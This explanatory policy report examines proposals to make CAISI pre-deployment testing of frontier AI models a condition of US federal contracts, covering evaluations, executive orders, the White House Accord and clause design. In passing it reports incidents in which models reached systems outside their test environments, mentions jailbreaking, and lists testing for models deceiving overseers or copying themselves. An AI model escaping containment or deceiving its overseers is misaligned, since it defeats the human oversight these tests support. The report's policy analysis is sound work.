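# Making CAISI Pre-Deployment Testing a Condition of US Federal AI Contracts

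## What is CAISI, and what would a testing condition change?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small office in the US Commerce Department that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or making chemical weapons. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency that develops measurements and standards and has no regulatory role. Since 2024, several frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, have voluntarily let the office examine new models before public release. The proposal would require developers that want federal AI contracts to let CAISI test their frontier models before release.

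In May 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation urged the Trump administration to make companies pass a review of their models' cyberattack and weapons capabilities before they can hold government contracts, the Miami Herald reported. A weaker condition would require developers only to give the testers access to their models, and they would stay eligible whatever the testers found. CAISI would then only have to measure and report, whereas a pass requirement would also need someone to decide what counts as failing.

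### An office with three names

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which was tasked with developing tests and guidelines for advanced AI. The institute followed President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of AI, published in the Federal Register on 1 November 2023. In August 2024, the institute announced its first agreements with developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

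The Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the office's name on 3 June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". The mission changed less than the rhetoric. CAISI would still evaluate models, focusing on "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also compare American systems with those of foreign rivals, look for hidden backdoors in the rivals' products, and oppose foreign rules that the administration considers burdensome to American companies. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described a shift of attention toward the commercial potential of AI, with the safety work continuing. The most relevant detail in the 2025 list of duties is that both the standards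 CAISI helps industry write and the agreements under which it tests are "voluntary". A testing condition would give the office much the same work, but developers would have much less choice about whether their models were tested.

The second renaming resulted from a government-wide change in terminology. On 29 September 2026, President Trump issued an executive order, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". As Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, the order uses the existing legal definition of AI, so the new term covers the same technology, including ordinary prediction software. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The duties on its current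 web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, match the 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

All three names are still in use. The September order set agencies no deadline and did not change documents already issued (Inside the Suits, *The government stops saying AI*, 2026), so anything from before the autumn keeps the older name. NIST's page for CAISSI still carries a news item about a "CAISI Assessment" of a Chinese model. A June 2026 draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" at NIST, which has CAISI's initials but a different full name. This report uses "CAISI" for every period, except in quotations and when discussing the institute of 2023 to 2025, because most of the argument about testing conditions took place while the office had that name.

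It is not settled who directs the office. Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House, after what a White House official described as coordination problems with the Commerce Department (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). In November the Associated Press, citing two unnamed former officials, reported that the centre had no permanent leader and that the administration had asked its officials to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026, carried by ABC News). Some critics fear that politics could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others expect the move to bring it prominence and perhaps money. The dispute would matter more under a testing condition, because the findings, or at least the decision to test, would then affect who may sell to the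 government.

### What a model evaluation is

Evaluating a model means giving it tasks under controlled conditions and measuring how well it does them. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), drawing on earlier work, distinguishes two uses for such tests. Developers and regulators use them to judge whether a system is safe to deploy, while organizations considering adopting it want to know whether it can do a particular job. CAISI's national security testing serves the first purpose, but an agency buying software mostly cares about the second. A model's ability to help with a nerve agent has no bearing on how well it drafts letters to veterans. A testing condition would therefore be an odd kind of purchasing requirement, since the buyer would be insisting on a test that is largely about dangers to other people.

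One example of an evaluation is DualChem, a 600-question chemistry test that Scale AI built in partnership with CAISI. It covers subjects such as designing and synthesizing molecules. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level training checked them. Many questions involve "dual use" procedures, which could yield something useful or something harmful. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the models generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 percent correctly.

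That score is hard to interpret without a comparison. A score of 67 percent would be alarming if trained chemists scored 50 on the same questions, but less so if they scored 95. Comparing it with the score of last year's best model would show how fast the ability is growing. Scale instead compared the models' ratings of how risky each question was with experts' ratings, and found that they often differed. Models usually answered questions even when they had identified them as potentially dual-use. The same questions can therefore test both a model's knowledge and whether its safeguards withhold that knowledge.

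A security official wants to know how much further a novice would get with the model than without it, and neither finding quite settles that. Evaluators call this difference "uplift". Methods for measuring it are still being developed, and NIST is taking comments on draft guidance about it until 22 February 2027. Question sets are popular partly because they are cheap to run. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) explains that software, often another language model, can mark the answers, which lets evaluators apply the same test to many systems. When CAISI introduced its own draft guidance of January 2026 in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it cautioned that automated tests "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives". Such tests also lose their value once the questions circulate.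 Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that models overfit to widely distributed tests, which is why the company held back the DualChem data.

The Associated Press report compares CAISI's work with car safety testing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets standards for manufacturers. CAISI tests AI models but has no power to set standards they must meet, and in 2026 it stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain systems performed.

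### What "before release" can mean

A frontier model reaches its users in stages. The developer's own staff may use it for coding and research before anyone outside the company knows about it. Selected partners often get access next, and the general public last. Testing could come before any of these stages, and its timing determines how much the model has already been used when testing begins.

Under the 2024 agreements, the institute was to have access to major new models before and after their public launch. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which set up a further voluntary framework, uses an earlier reference point: a developer may give the government up to 30 days with a model before releasing it to other "trusted partners", as Tillipman (2026) describes in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer*. Testing before the developer's own employees use the model would be earlier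 still, and would suit anyone worried that a model might be stolen or do damage before its official release. A contract term that specified only "before release" would encourage each developer to choose the latest of these points, the public launch.

### How the government buys

A federal department that wants an AI assistant for its staff may be able to order one through the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchasing agreements that other agencies can use. GSA also runs USAi, a platform on which agencies try out and adopt AI models, and in March 2026 CAISI signed a memorandum promising to support the evaluation of AI for it. If no existing agreement fits, the department issues a solicitation, a document that states what it wants to buy, on what terms, and how it will choose among vendors. A contracting officer, the official with authority to commit the government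 to a contract, handles the purchase and signs the contract. The rules come mainly from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which applies across most of the government and which individual agencies supplement with their own rules.

A testing requirement could be a condition of eligibility for award. The solicitation would state that only developers that give CAISI access can win, and the contracting officer would reject the others regardless of quality or price. The requirement could instead be an evaluation factor, one of the criteria on which the agency rates competing bids. A developer that had not given CAISI access could still win, but its bid would be rated lower. Tillipman calls the first form a floor and the second a discriminator, and thinks the discriminator is often more powerful at the start because it changes what vendors do before anyone has announced a mandate.

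The requirement could also be a contract clause, which binds the vendor after signature. Unlike an eligibility rule, which applies on the day of the award, a clause can cover models that the developer has not yet trained, for as long as the contract runs. A vendor that breaks the clause can lose the contract. Department of Energy contracting officers already insert a clause in the relevant contracts for another AI policy, the administration's "Unbiased AI Principles," and warn that noncompliance may lead to termination.

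### A licence, a contract condition and a voluntary agreement

Public debate about government testing often confuses three different arrangements. They differ most clearly in what happens to a developer that has finished a new model and refuses to let the government test it.

Under a voluntary agreement, a developer can decline testing or withdraw from it and still sell its model to anyone, including federal agencies. This is roughly the position today, and the companies have reasons to like it. In *A blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI counts its pre-deployment work with CAISI among the existing building blocks of a national safety framework. Tillipman argues that the industry welcomed Executive Order 14409 partly because accepting a voluntary regime is the best argument against a mandatory one.

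Under a contract condition, a company that refused testing would break no law and could still publish its model and sell it to any private customer in the country. The only direct consequence would be losing the federal contracts that carried the condition. A licence requirement would be much stricter, because the company could not lawfully release the model to anyone without the government's permission. Executive Order 14409 expressly states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

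Tillipman argues that the disclaimer may be sincere and still offer little protection, because the government can compel companies through its purchasing. The federal government is the largest buyer, writes the purchasing rules and controls who can sell to it. The major frontier developers already sell to the government and want to sell more. Contractors in that position seldom walk away and instead bargain over terms, as technology leaders apparently did over the order itself, whose access window shrank from 90 days in the draft to 30 in the signed version.

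This argument is persuasive for companies that want to sell a lot to the federal government. It is weaker for a developer that sells little to agencies and has no plans to sell more, although the condition may still apply indirectly if another company sells the government a product that contains the developer's model. Even strong pressure would not make the condition a licence, because a developer willing to give up federal revenue could still release a very dangerous model to the public with no government test.

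Whether the proposal would work depends first on how many of the developers that matter need federal business, and on whether the executive branch can impose the condition without Congress. It also depends on whether CAISI could test models well and quickly enough to make testing a condition of sale, what the consequences of a bad result should be, and whether the government could keep what it learned secret.

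## What do the voluntary arrangements give the government now?

CAISI has agreements to test models from five developers, and since August 2026 the White House has offered developers a second route under Executive Order 14409. Six companies have also promised President Trump that they will hire outside auditors, and CAISI has agreed to help GSA evaluate AI products for federal buyers. No law requires companies to take part in these arrangements, and many of the terms are secret.

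### The agreements with developers

In the memoranda of August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to major new models. They also agreed to joint research on how to evaluate a model's capabilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. NIST announced that the institute, working with the UK AI Safety Institute, planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

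CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the programme on 5 May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had also renegotiated the older partnerships to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson confirmed that the arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding), according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

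Most of what is public about how the testing works comes from the May announcement. Developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. These versions matter because evaluators learn little about what information a model could provide if it refuses to answer a question about nerve agents, and a determined user may find a way around the refusal. Experts from other agencies can join the evaluations and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where evaluators can use threat information that they could not show to a company's ordinary staff.

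Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* presents the company's agreement largely as a research partnership. Microsoft argues that better evaluation methods need sustained collaboration as well as one-off tests, and offers its technical staff and operating experience.

NIST described the agreements in its announcements but did not include their text. Outsiders therefore do not know how long before release a developer must hand over a model, which models count as "major", whether a developer may refuse to supply a version without safeguards, or how either side can end an agreement.

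Neither announcement mentions a power to delay a release. NIST wrote in 2026 that the agreements drive "voluntary product improvements", which suggests that a developer can still release a model after CAISI points out a problem with it. A confidential clause could forbid this, but that would be surprising in an agreement with an office that has no regulatory powers.

### What the testing has produced

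By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that the public could not yet use. The total is hard to interpret because NIST counted assessments made both before and after release, and did not say how many models were covered or how many assessments led a developer to change anything.

The public has seen little of this work. In December 2024 the US and UK institutes published a joint pre-deployment evaluation of o1, then OpenAI's newest model. They compared its abilities in hacking, biology and software development with those of earlier models. On publicly available hacking challenges, o1 solved 45 percent, against 35 percent for the best earlier model tested. Those scores are now out of date, but the design shows that a short pre-release test can compare a new model with those already on the market. The o1 report appears to be the most recent pre-deployment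 evaluation of an American model in NIST's list of the office's publications.

Developers have disclosed some results themselves. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI said its work with NIST yielded insights about two previously unknown security vulnerabilities, and it expanded the partnership to include "red-teaming" its AI agents, or attacking them to find weaknesses. The vulnerability insights are probably the most concrete benefit on the public record. Developers are happy to announce findings like these because they lead to a safer product, but the public might never learn of a finding that a model gave real help to a would-be bomb maker.

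On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to halt its public reports on model assessments while the government implemented the order. Tillipman repeats this account and adds that testing continued internally. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* notes that the Journal relied on unnamed sources. The Journal's report worried some in Congress. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office cites it and praises the centre for showing the public how Chinese models compare with American ones.

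CAISI has since resumed reporting on Chinese models. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download and run) at its release in June. Its overall abilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, about six months older, and its hacking abilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, about four months older. According to the summary that NIST (2026) released on 17 July, the model may also be harder to hijack or "jailbreak" (trick into ignoring its safeguards) than other Chinese open-weight models. This offers limited protection, because people who run such a model on their own computers can circumvent its safeguards.

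CAISI and the UK institute also tested the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and NIST published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot had launched the model on 16 July and planned to release its weights by 27 July. A report on another Z.ai model, GLM-5.3, followed. The Associated Press's claim in November, carried by ABC News, that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad.

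The evidence fits the account better for American models. NIST has listed no evaluations of them since June, although it has issued two documents on good practice, including one on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing. The halt may still apply to these models, but CAISI seems to have published very few reports on them in the year and a half before it, so the lack of new ones is weak evidence that it does. Whether or not the halt still applies, the agreements give officials information that the public and most federal buyers do not get.

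### Executive Order 14409, step by step

The executive order of 2 June 2026 created a second route to early access, aimed only at models' abilities in cyberattack and defence. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, carries the text as *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave the Treasury, the Defense Department (which it calls the Department of War) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up the process, in consultation with NIST and several White House offices.

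These agencies first had to develop a classified benchmark to test how well a model can carry out advanced cyber operations, and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides which models reach that level. The director must consult other officials, but neither CAISI nor NIST makes the decision.

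The agencies also had to work with the developers to design a voluntary framework, under which a developer can ask whether a model still under development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can offer the government up to 30 days of early access. They then choose together which trusted partners will get the model next. The order links this step to protecting critical infrastructure. A power company or hospital network that gets early access to a model that is good at hacking can use it to find and fix flaws in its own systems before attackers have the same tool.

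A developer that hands over an unreleased model takes a risk, since a leak could give away years of work. The order therefore makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but leaves their content to the framework. It also creates no right enforceable against the government in court, so a company whose model leaked could not sue under the order alone.

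The same section of the order ends with a disclaimer of any licensing or preclearance requirement. The White House's *Fact Sheet* repeats the disclaimer and describes the benchmark as a process "against which industry may assess their models".

Before Trump signed the order, the administration cut the access period from 90 days to 30 and changed its terms. In May, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the draft order described a framework in which developers would share models "at least 90 days before public release". The 30 days in the signed order are a maximum, so a developer that gave the government three days would still comply. The period also ends when the model is released to trusted partners, which may be weeks before the public launch. A developer that gave the government the full 30 days and then gave its partners two months could in principle match the notice in the draft, but nothing requires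 it to do so.

*New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, suggests that the order may not change much. The largest developers were already letting CAISI test their models, so the order mostly extends an existing practice to more agencies. That seems right about access, but the classified designation is new, and a developer cannot prevent it by declining to take part. Tillipman notes that the order does not require the NSA director to wait for a developer's request.

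### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete, but would not reveal its contents or say when companies would start using it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, so the White House chose to withhold it. Officials planned to share the details only with participating companies, Axios reported the next day in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

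Outsiders know the framework's contents mainly through people who attended or heard about a White House meeting with industry on 4 August. They told Axios, for another *Scoop* (2026), that the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. It excludes open models and includes an express statement that nothing in it restricts them once developers have released them. During the review, the government would limit which employees could use a model, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of access. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, with no single office in charge.

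Officials at the meeting reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Testers then see nearly the same product that customers will get, whereas an early version may behave quite differently. But a developer that learns of a serious problem two weeks before launch has little time to fix it and a strong commercial reason not to delay the launch. The preference for late testing also fits poorly with the order's timetable, which puts government access before release to trusted partners.

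Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Critics have warned that the government may be quietly deciding which companies get a head start (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). It was still unpublished the next day (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

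A Freedom of Information Act lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy has revealed little so far. The group received 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) suggested that perhaps the "mostly blank pages *are* the policy". The administration later declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

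A federal contract clause requiring vendors to join the framework would bind some of them to terms they have never seen. Anonymous accounts of a meeting describe the known protections, but they are a weak basis for deciding whether to hand over a company's most valuable asset.

Early access began before the framework and the August meeting. Forlini reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 came out on 9 July. Google announced on 21 July that it had given officials its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

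### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the day he ordered agencies to start writing the term "Super Intelligence", Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. At the launch, Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

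The two-page accord sets out four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use. It watches for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and tries to ensure that its models do not break into other systems.
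- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord covers more than the June order. A developer whose models score unremarkably on the NSA's benchmark could still have poor control over what those models do during testing. That concern had become pressing by September, after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed incidents in which models reached systems outside their test environments.

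The companies had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published dates for them after a meeting with the administration's AI task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have held a meeting of the board committee that reviews compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

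None of the four layers gives CAISI access to a model. The company hires the auditor, and the auditor reports to the company's board. The audit covers the company's controls, so an auditor might confirm that a developer checks every model for biological risks without measuring how much the model could help someone make a pathogen. The government could learn a lot from the audit reports if the companies chose to share them, but the published commitments do not include sharing them. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding. In November the Associated Press noted that the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance.

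### The link to federal purchasing

CAISI's March 2026 memorandum with GSA already ties CAISI's work to purchasing. The evaluations it supports on USAi cover performance, security and how well a product works in federal employees' everyday tasks, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026). MeriTalk's *GSA, NIST Launch AI Evaluation Standards Partnership* reports that CAISI will choose and interpret benchmarks and do hands-on testing.

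The memorandum also promises guidelines for "pre-deployment assessments", meaning tests done before a federal agency adopts a product, which may already have been on sale for months. GSA describes the goal as helping agencies adopt AI faster and more securely. In CAISI's agreements with developers, by contrast, pre-deployment testing happens before the public can use a model.

The memorandum between CAISI and GSA is the closest existing arrangement to a testing condition. Under it, CAISI tests models for GSA, the government's central buyer, which gives the two agencies a reason to agree on methods. Neither agency has announced that a vendor must let CAISI test its unreleased models to appear on USAi. Adding that requirement would be a much smaller administrative step than setting up a new relationship between the agencies, which is part of why Tillipman thinks purchasing could turn voluntary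 testing into a mandate.

### What a developer can still refuse

Developers can choose which voluntary commitments to make, and can decline to sign an agreement with CAISI. Meta and Nvidia both signed the September accord, but neither was among the five companies with announced CAISI agreements in May. Microsoft had a CAISI agreement but did not sign the accord.

Developers that have signed with CAISI probably keep a good deal of control. They can apparently decide which of its suggestions to adopt, and NIST's announcement says they "frequently" supply a version without safeguards, which implies that they do not always do so. NIST has not published the terms that determine whether they can hold back a particular model or end the agreement at short notice, and no public document sets a penalty for leaving.

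The June order does not require developers to ask whether their models are covered or to give the government access to covered models. A participating developer can offer less than 30 days of access. It can also hand over the model late in development, which officials reportedly prefer. The accord's signatories could miss the December and January deadlines without breaking any law, though they would have to explain the delay to the president, who announced the deal publicly.

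Washington can still stop a model through other powers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department's export-control bureau ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Forlini reports that this effectively took the models off the market until the company had worked with the government to strengthen their security. Anthropic could not decline the order, unlike a request made under a voluntary agreement. But the order apparently did not result from the government's own testing. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, another company seems to have told the bureau about a loophole in the models' restrictions on finding software vulnerabilities.

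## Who proposes tying contracts to testing, and how would it be done?

The most direct proposal came from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which wrote to President Trump on 11 May 2026, about three weeks before he signed Executive Order 14409. The White House was then deciding how to respond to Anthropic's Mythos, a model that could make complex cyberattacks easier and quicker. The press had reported that the administration planned to screen frontier models before release. Brad Carson, the group's president, welcomed the screening and suggested ways to enforce it.

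### The May 2026 letter

Carson listed three measures that he thought would make the screening enforceable immediately. NIST and CAISI would write the evaluation methods, benchmarks and disclosure formats. Federal agencies would award contracts only to developers that had completed the evaluation and received "a greenlight for release". Developers would also have to report on cyber and weapons risks under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information from industry for national defence.

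The greenlight makes this a pass-fail condition, but Carson did not say who would give it or what result would prevent it. He wanted CAISI to have at least "a technical-advisory role" and suggested that the national laboratories might help. Godoy (2026), in *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*, reported for Reuters that CAISI would take the lead on developing mandatory requirements. This fairly summarizes what the letter says about methods, but the letter would allow another body to decide which models pass.

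Carson proposed choosing developers by how much they spend or earn, because he expected any technical threshold for individual models to go out of date quickly. The review would cover any developer that had spent at least $100 million on computing to train frontier models in the previous 12 months, and any frontier developer with at least $500 million in annual revenue from AI products and services. Affiliated companies would count together, so a developer could not avoid review by splitting itself up. A company that earns billions from products built on other developers' models would apparently not be covered, since the revenue test applies only to companies that develop frontier models.

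Reviewers would test whether a model can carry out cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Carson also suggested considering less established areas, such as whether a model can deceive its overseers, copy itself or automate AI research.

He did not expect the system to rely on purchasing alone for long. The next president could easily reverse an executive order, so he urged Trump to work with Congress on a statute. He also wanted the Commerce Department to have a permanent enforcement office. The office could impose civil penalties for administrative failures, and would refer misrepresentation to the Federal Trade Commission and wilful criminal violations to the Justice Department.

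Americans for Responsible Innovation's later blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), has no contract condition. It proposes binding federal safety standards, government examiners and statutory penalties. It also uses a different threshold, covering developers that have both spent $100 million on training in the past year and trained, or started training, a model with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The group may still favour contract conditions as a stopgap, but its main proposal is now a statute.

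### Other proposals

Very few other proposals make CAISI testing a condition of purchase. The closest is in OpenAI's blueprint of 2 June, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI recommends that agencies ban frontier systems from government-owned computers and devices unless they have undergone "a recognized safety evaluation". It also recommends that, in sensitive settings, agencies refuse to buy products that rely on unevaluated frontier models.

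OpenAI does not name CAISI in that recommendation. It may well have CAISI in mind, since elsewhere in the blueprint it wants Congress to make CAISI evaluation mandatory before public release, but the wording would also allow a private evaluator. Carson's plan would require a developer to clear the government's review before launch, while OpenAI's purchasing rule would let an agency buy a model that had already been on sale for a year, as long as a recognized evaluation had taken place before the purchase. OpenAI also wants evaluators to assess the system as the agency will use it, with its safeguards on. The buyer would learn more about the product from such a test, but security officials would learn less about what the model could do without those safeguards.

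In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Khan (2026) discusses the blueprint and calls this purchasing rule "one of the more enforceable levers in the document", because the government already controls what it buys. Her main criticism is that no recognized evaluation exists yet. If agencies banned unevaluated models before anyone had settled what counts as an evaluation, they could end up buying only from a few established companies.

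The idea of using government purchasing to enforce AI safety is older than either proposal. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, recommended sorting AI systems by risk, setting risk management practices for each category, and using the level of risk to decide which systems need compliance audits. Outside auditors would help because the government lacks enough skilled staff. The plan relies on checking how suppliers manage risk and does not need early access to unreleased models.

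### Three routes to a mandate

Tillipman, an associate dean for government procurement law at George Washington University, explains how purchasing could make testing compulsory without anyone creating a licence. She is not campaigning for this. In March 2026, she called regulation by contract "flexible yet profoundly inadequate" in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026). Her June article describes three routes, starting with the most formal and visible.

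Congress could pass a law allowing agencies to buy only AI models that CAISI has tested before deployment. The proposal is modeled on Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which required agencies to buy information technology that people with disabilities can use. Vendors had to document that their products complied, and other large buyers began asking for the same documents. Most vendors found it cheaper to make one accessible product than to maintain separate federal and commercial versions, so the purchasing rule changed what private customers bought. A testing law could spread similarly, since a developer that submits its flagship model to CAISI to win federal sales will usually sell that same model to everyone else. The analogy is weaker for developers that sell little to the government, and Congress has not passed such a law for frontier models.

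The second route is through the executive branch. The president issues an order, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turns it into guidance for agencies, and the agencies then change their purchasing rules or authorize temporary departures from them. A different AI policy has already followed this route. Trump's order on "Preventing Woke AI" led to an OMB memo on "Unbiased AI Principles", and the Department of Energy then told its contracting officers to treat compliance as "material" to whether a vendor can win a contract and be paid. A contractor that falsely certifies compliance with a material requirement risks a lawsuit under the False Claims Act. A president could impose a testing condition the same way, within legal limits that a later section examines.

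The least visible route needs no order or new rule. An agency buying an AI system can include participation in government testing in the criteria for that purchase. A contracting officer can also consider participation when judging whether a vendor is "responsible", meaning able to perform the contract properly, if participation bears on matters such as security. A large contractor can demand the same commitment from its AI suppliers.

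Agencies have their own reasons to require testing. Most cannot test a frontier model's hacking abilities themselves, and Tillipman points out that no agency wants to have chosen the model behind a major cyber incident. A record of government testing helps an agency defend its choice. She also notes that the technology leaders who helped cancel the first signing ceremony for Executive Order 14409 would find it much harder to fight thousands of separate solicitations.

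Her account of this route is a prediction based on how agencies have treated other kinds of assurance, such as cloud security. She gives no example of a solicitation that already rewards frontier-model testing. Departments would probably also differ, with one insisting on testing and another ignoring it.

### One purchase under two clauses

Suppose a department wants an AI assistant to summarize case files, and two developers bid. Company A has declined to let CAISI test its models, while Company B has agreed. The department could make testing a minimum requirement with a clause like this:

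> To be eligible for award, an offeror must show that the developer of each frontier model in its offer gives CAISI access to its new frontier models before public release. The contracting officer will reject any offer without this evidence.

Alternatively, it could make testing an advantage in scoring:

> The department will score offers out of 100 points. An offer earns 10 of those points if every developer of a frontier model in the offer gives CAISI access to its new frontier models before public release. An offer that does not earn these points is still eligible for award.

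Both drafts require only access. Carson's version would replace access with a passing result.

On price and quality, which make up the other 90 points, Company A earns 84 and Company B earns 76. Under the minimum requirement, the contracting officer rejects Company A's offer at the start, regardless of these scores, and Company B wins with the weaker product. Under the scoring clause, Company B gains the remaining 10 points and wins 86 to 84.

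If Company B's product were worse and earned only 70 points for price and quality, the two clauses would produce different winners. Company B would still win under the minimum requirement, as the only eligible bidder. Under the scoring clause, the 10-point bonus for testing would bring it to only 80, and Company A would win without giving CAISI access to its models. Company A can refuse testing and still win whenever it is more than 10 points better on everything else. If the department raised the bonus to 40 points, hardly any company could refuse and still win, although testing would remain formally optional. Agencies often rate bids in words such as "outstanding" or "acceptable" instead of points, which makes it harder for a bidder to see how much refusing would hurt its chances.

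A scoring advantage can gradually become a minimum requirement. After losing a few close competitions, Company A may decide that testing costs less than the lost sales. Once every serious bidder has agreed to testing, the 10 points no longer separate them, and the department can make testing compulsory without excluding any of its usual suppliers. New companies then have to agree to testing to compete at all. Tillipman expects this kind of change, and cites FedRAMP, the cloud security programme, where guidance became a practical requirement and later part of a statute. The reverse can also happen, since a department that receives only one eligible bid may well replace the requirement with a scoring advantage to restore competition.

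Either clause depends on the department knowing which models are inside the product. Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026) explains that GSA's draft rule of 6 March would require contractors to identify any AI system they use in performing a contract. GSA could add the rule to existing agreements as well as new ones. A testing condition could use the same disclosure.

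### The arguments for and against using contracts

Supporters of the contract route mostly emphasize speed. Carson wanted measures that the administration could enforce before Congress acted, and Khan makes a similar point about purchasing in general. *US relationship with frontier AI developers takes the spotlight* (Whitford, 2026) reported in May that the Trump administration was using federal contracts as "a mechanism of influence" over developers. The Defense Department is the largest federal buyer of technology, and Axios' *AI+ Government* notes that the department's contract requirements can become de facto rules well beyond military systems.

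Most critics have attacked a stricter idea, a government approval process for all new models. Their objections apply only partly to a contract condition, which affects only federal sales.

One objection is that voluntary testing already works. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that the government does not need coercive powers because CAISI already evaluates frontier models rigorously before deployment. Carson drew the opposite conclusion from the voluntary agreements, which he thought showed that the industry itself was coming to see its models as "too consequential for national security to rely on developer discretion alone". High participation weakens the case for a condition, since developers that already cooperate would do much the same as before. A condition would mainly help by keeping them in the programme and bringing in holdouts that want federal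 business, so its value depends heavily on how likely developers are to withdraw.

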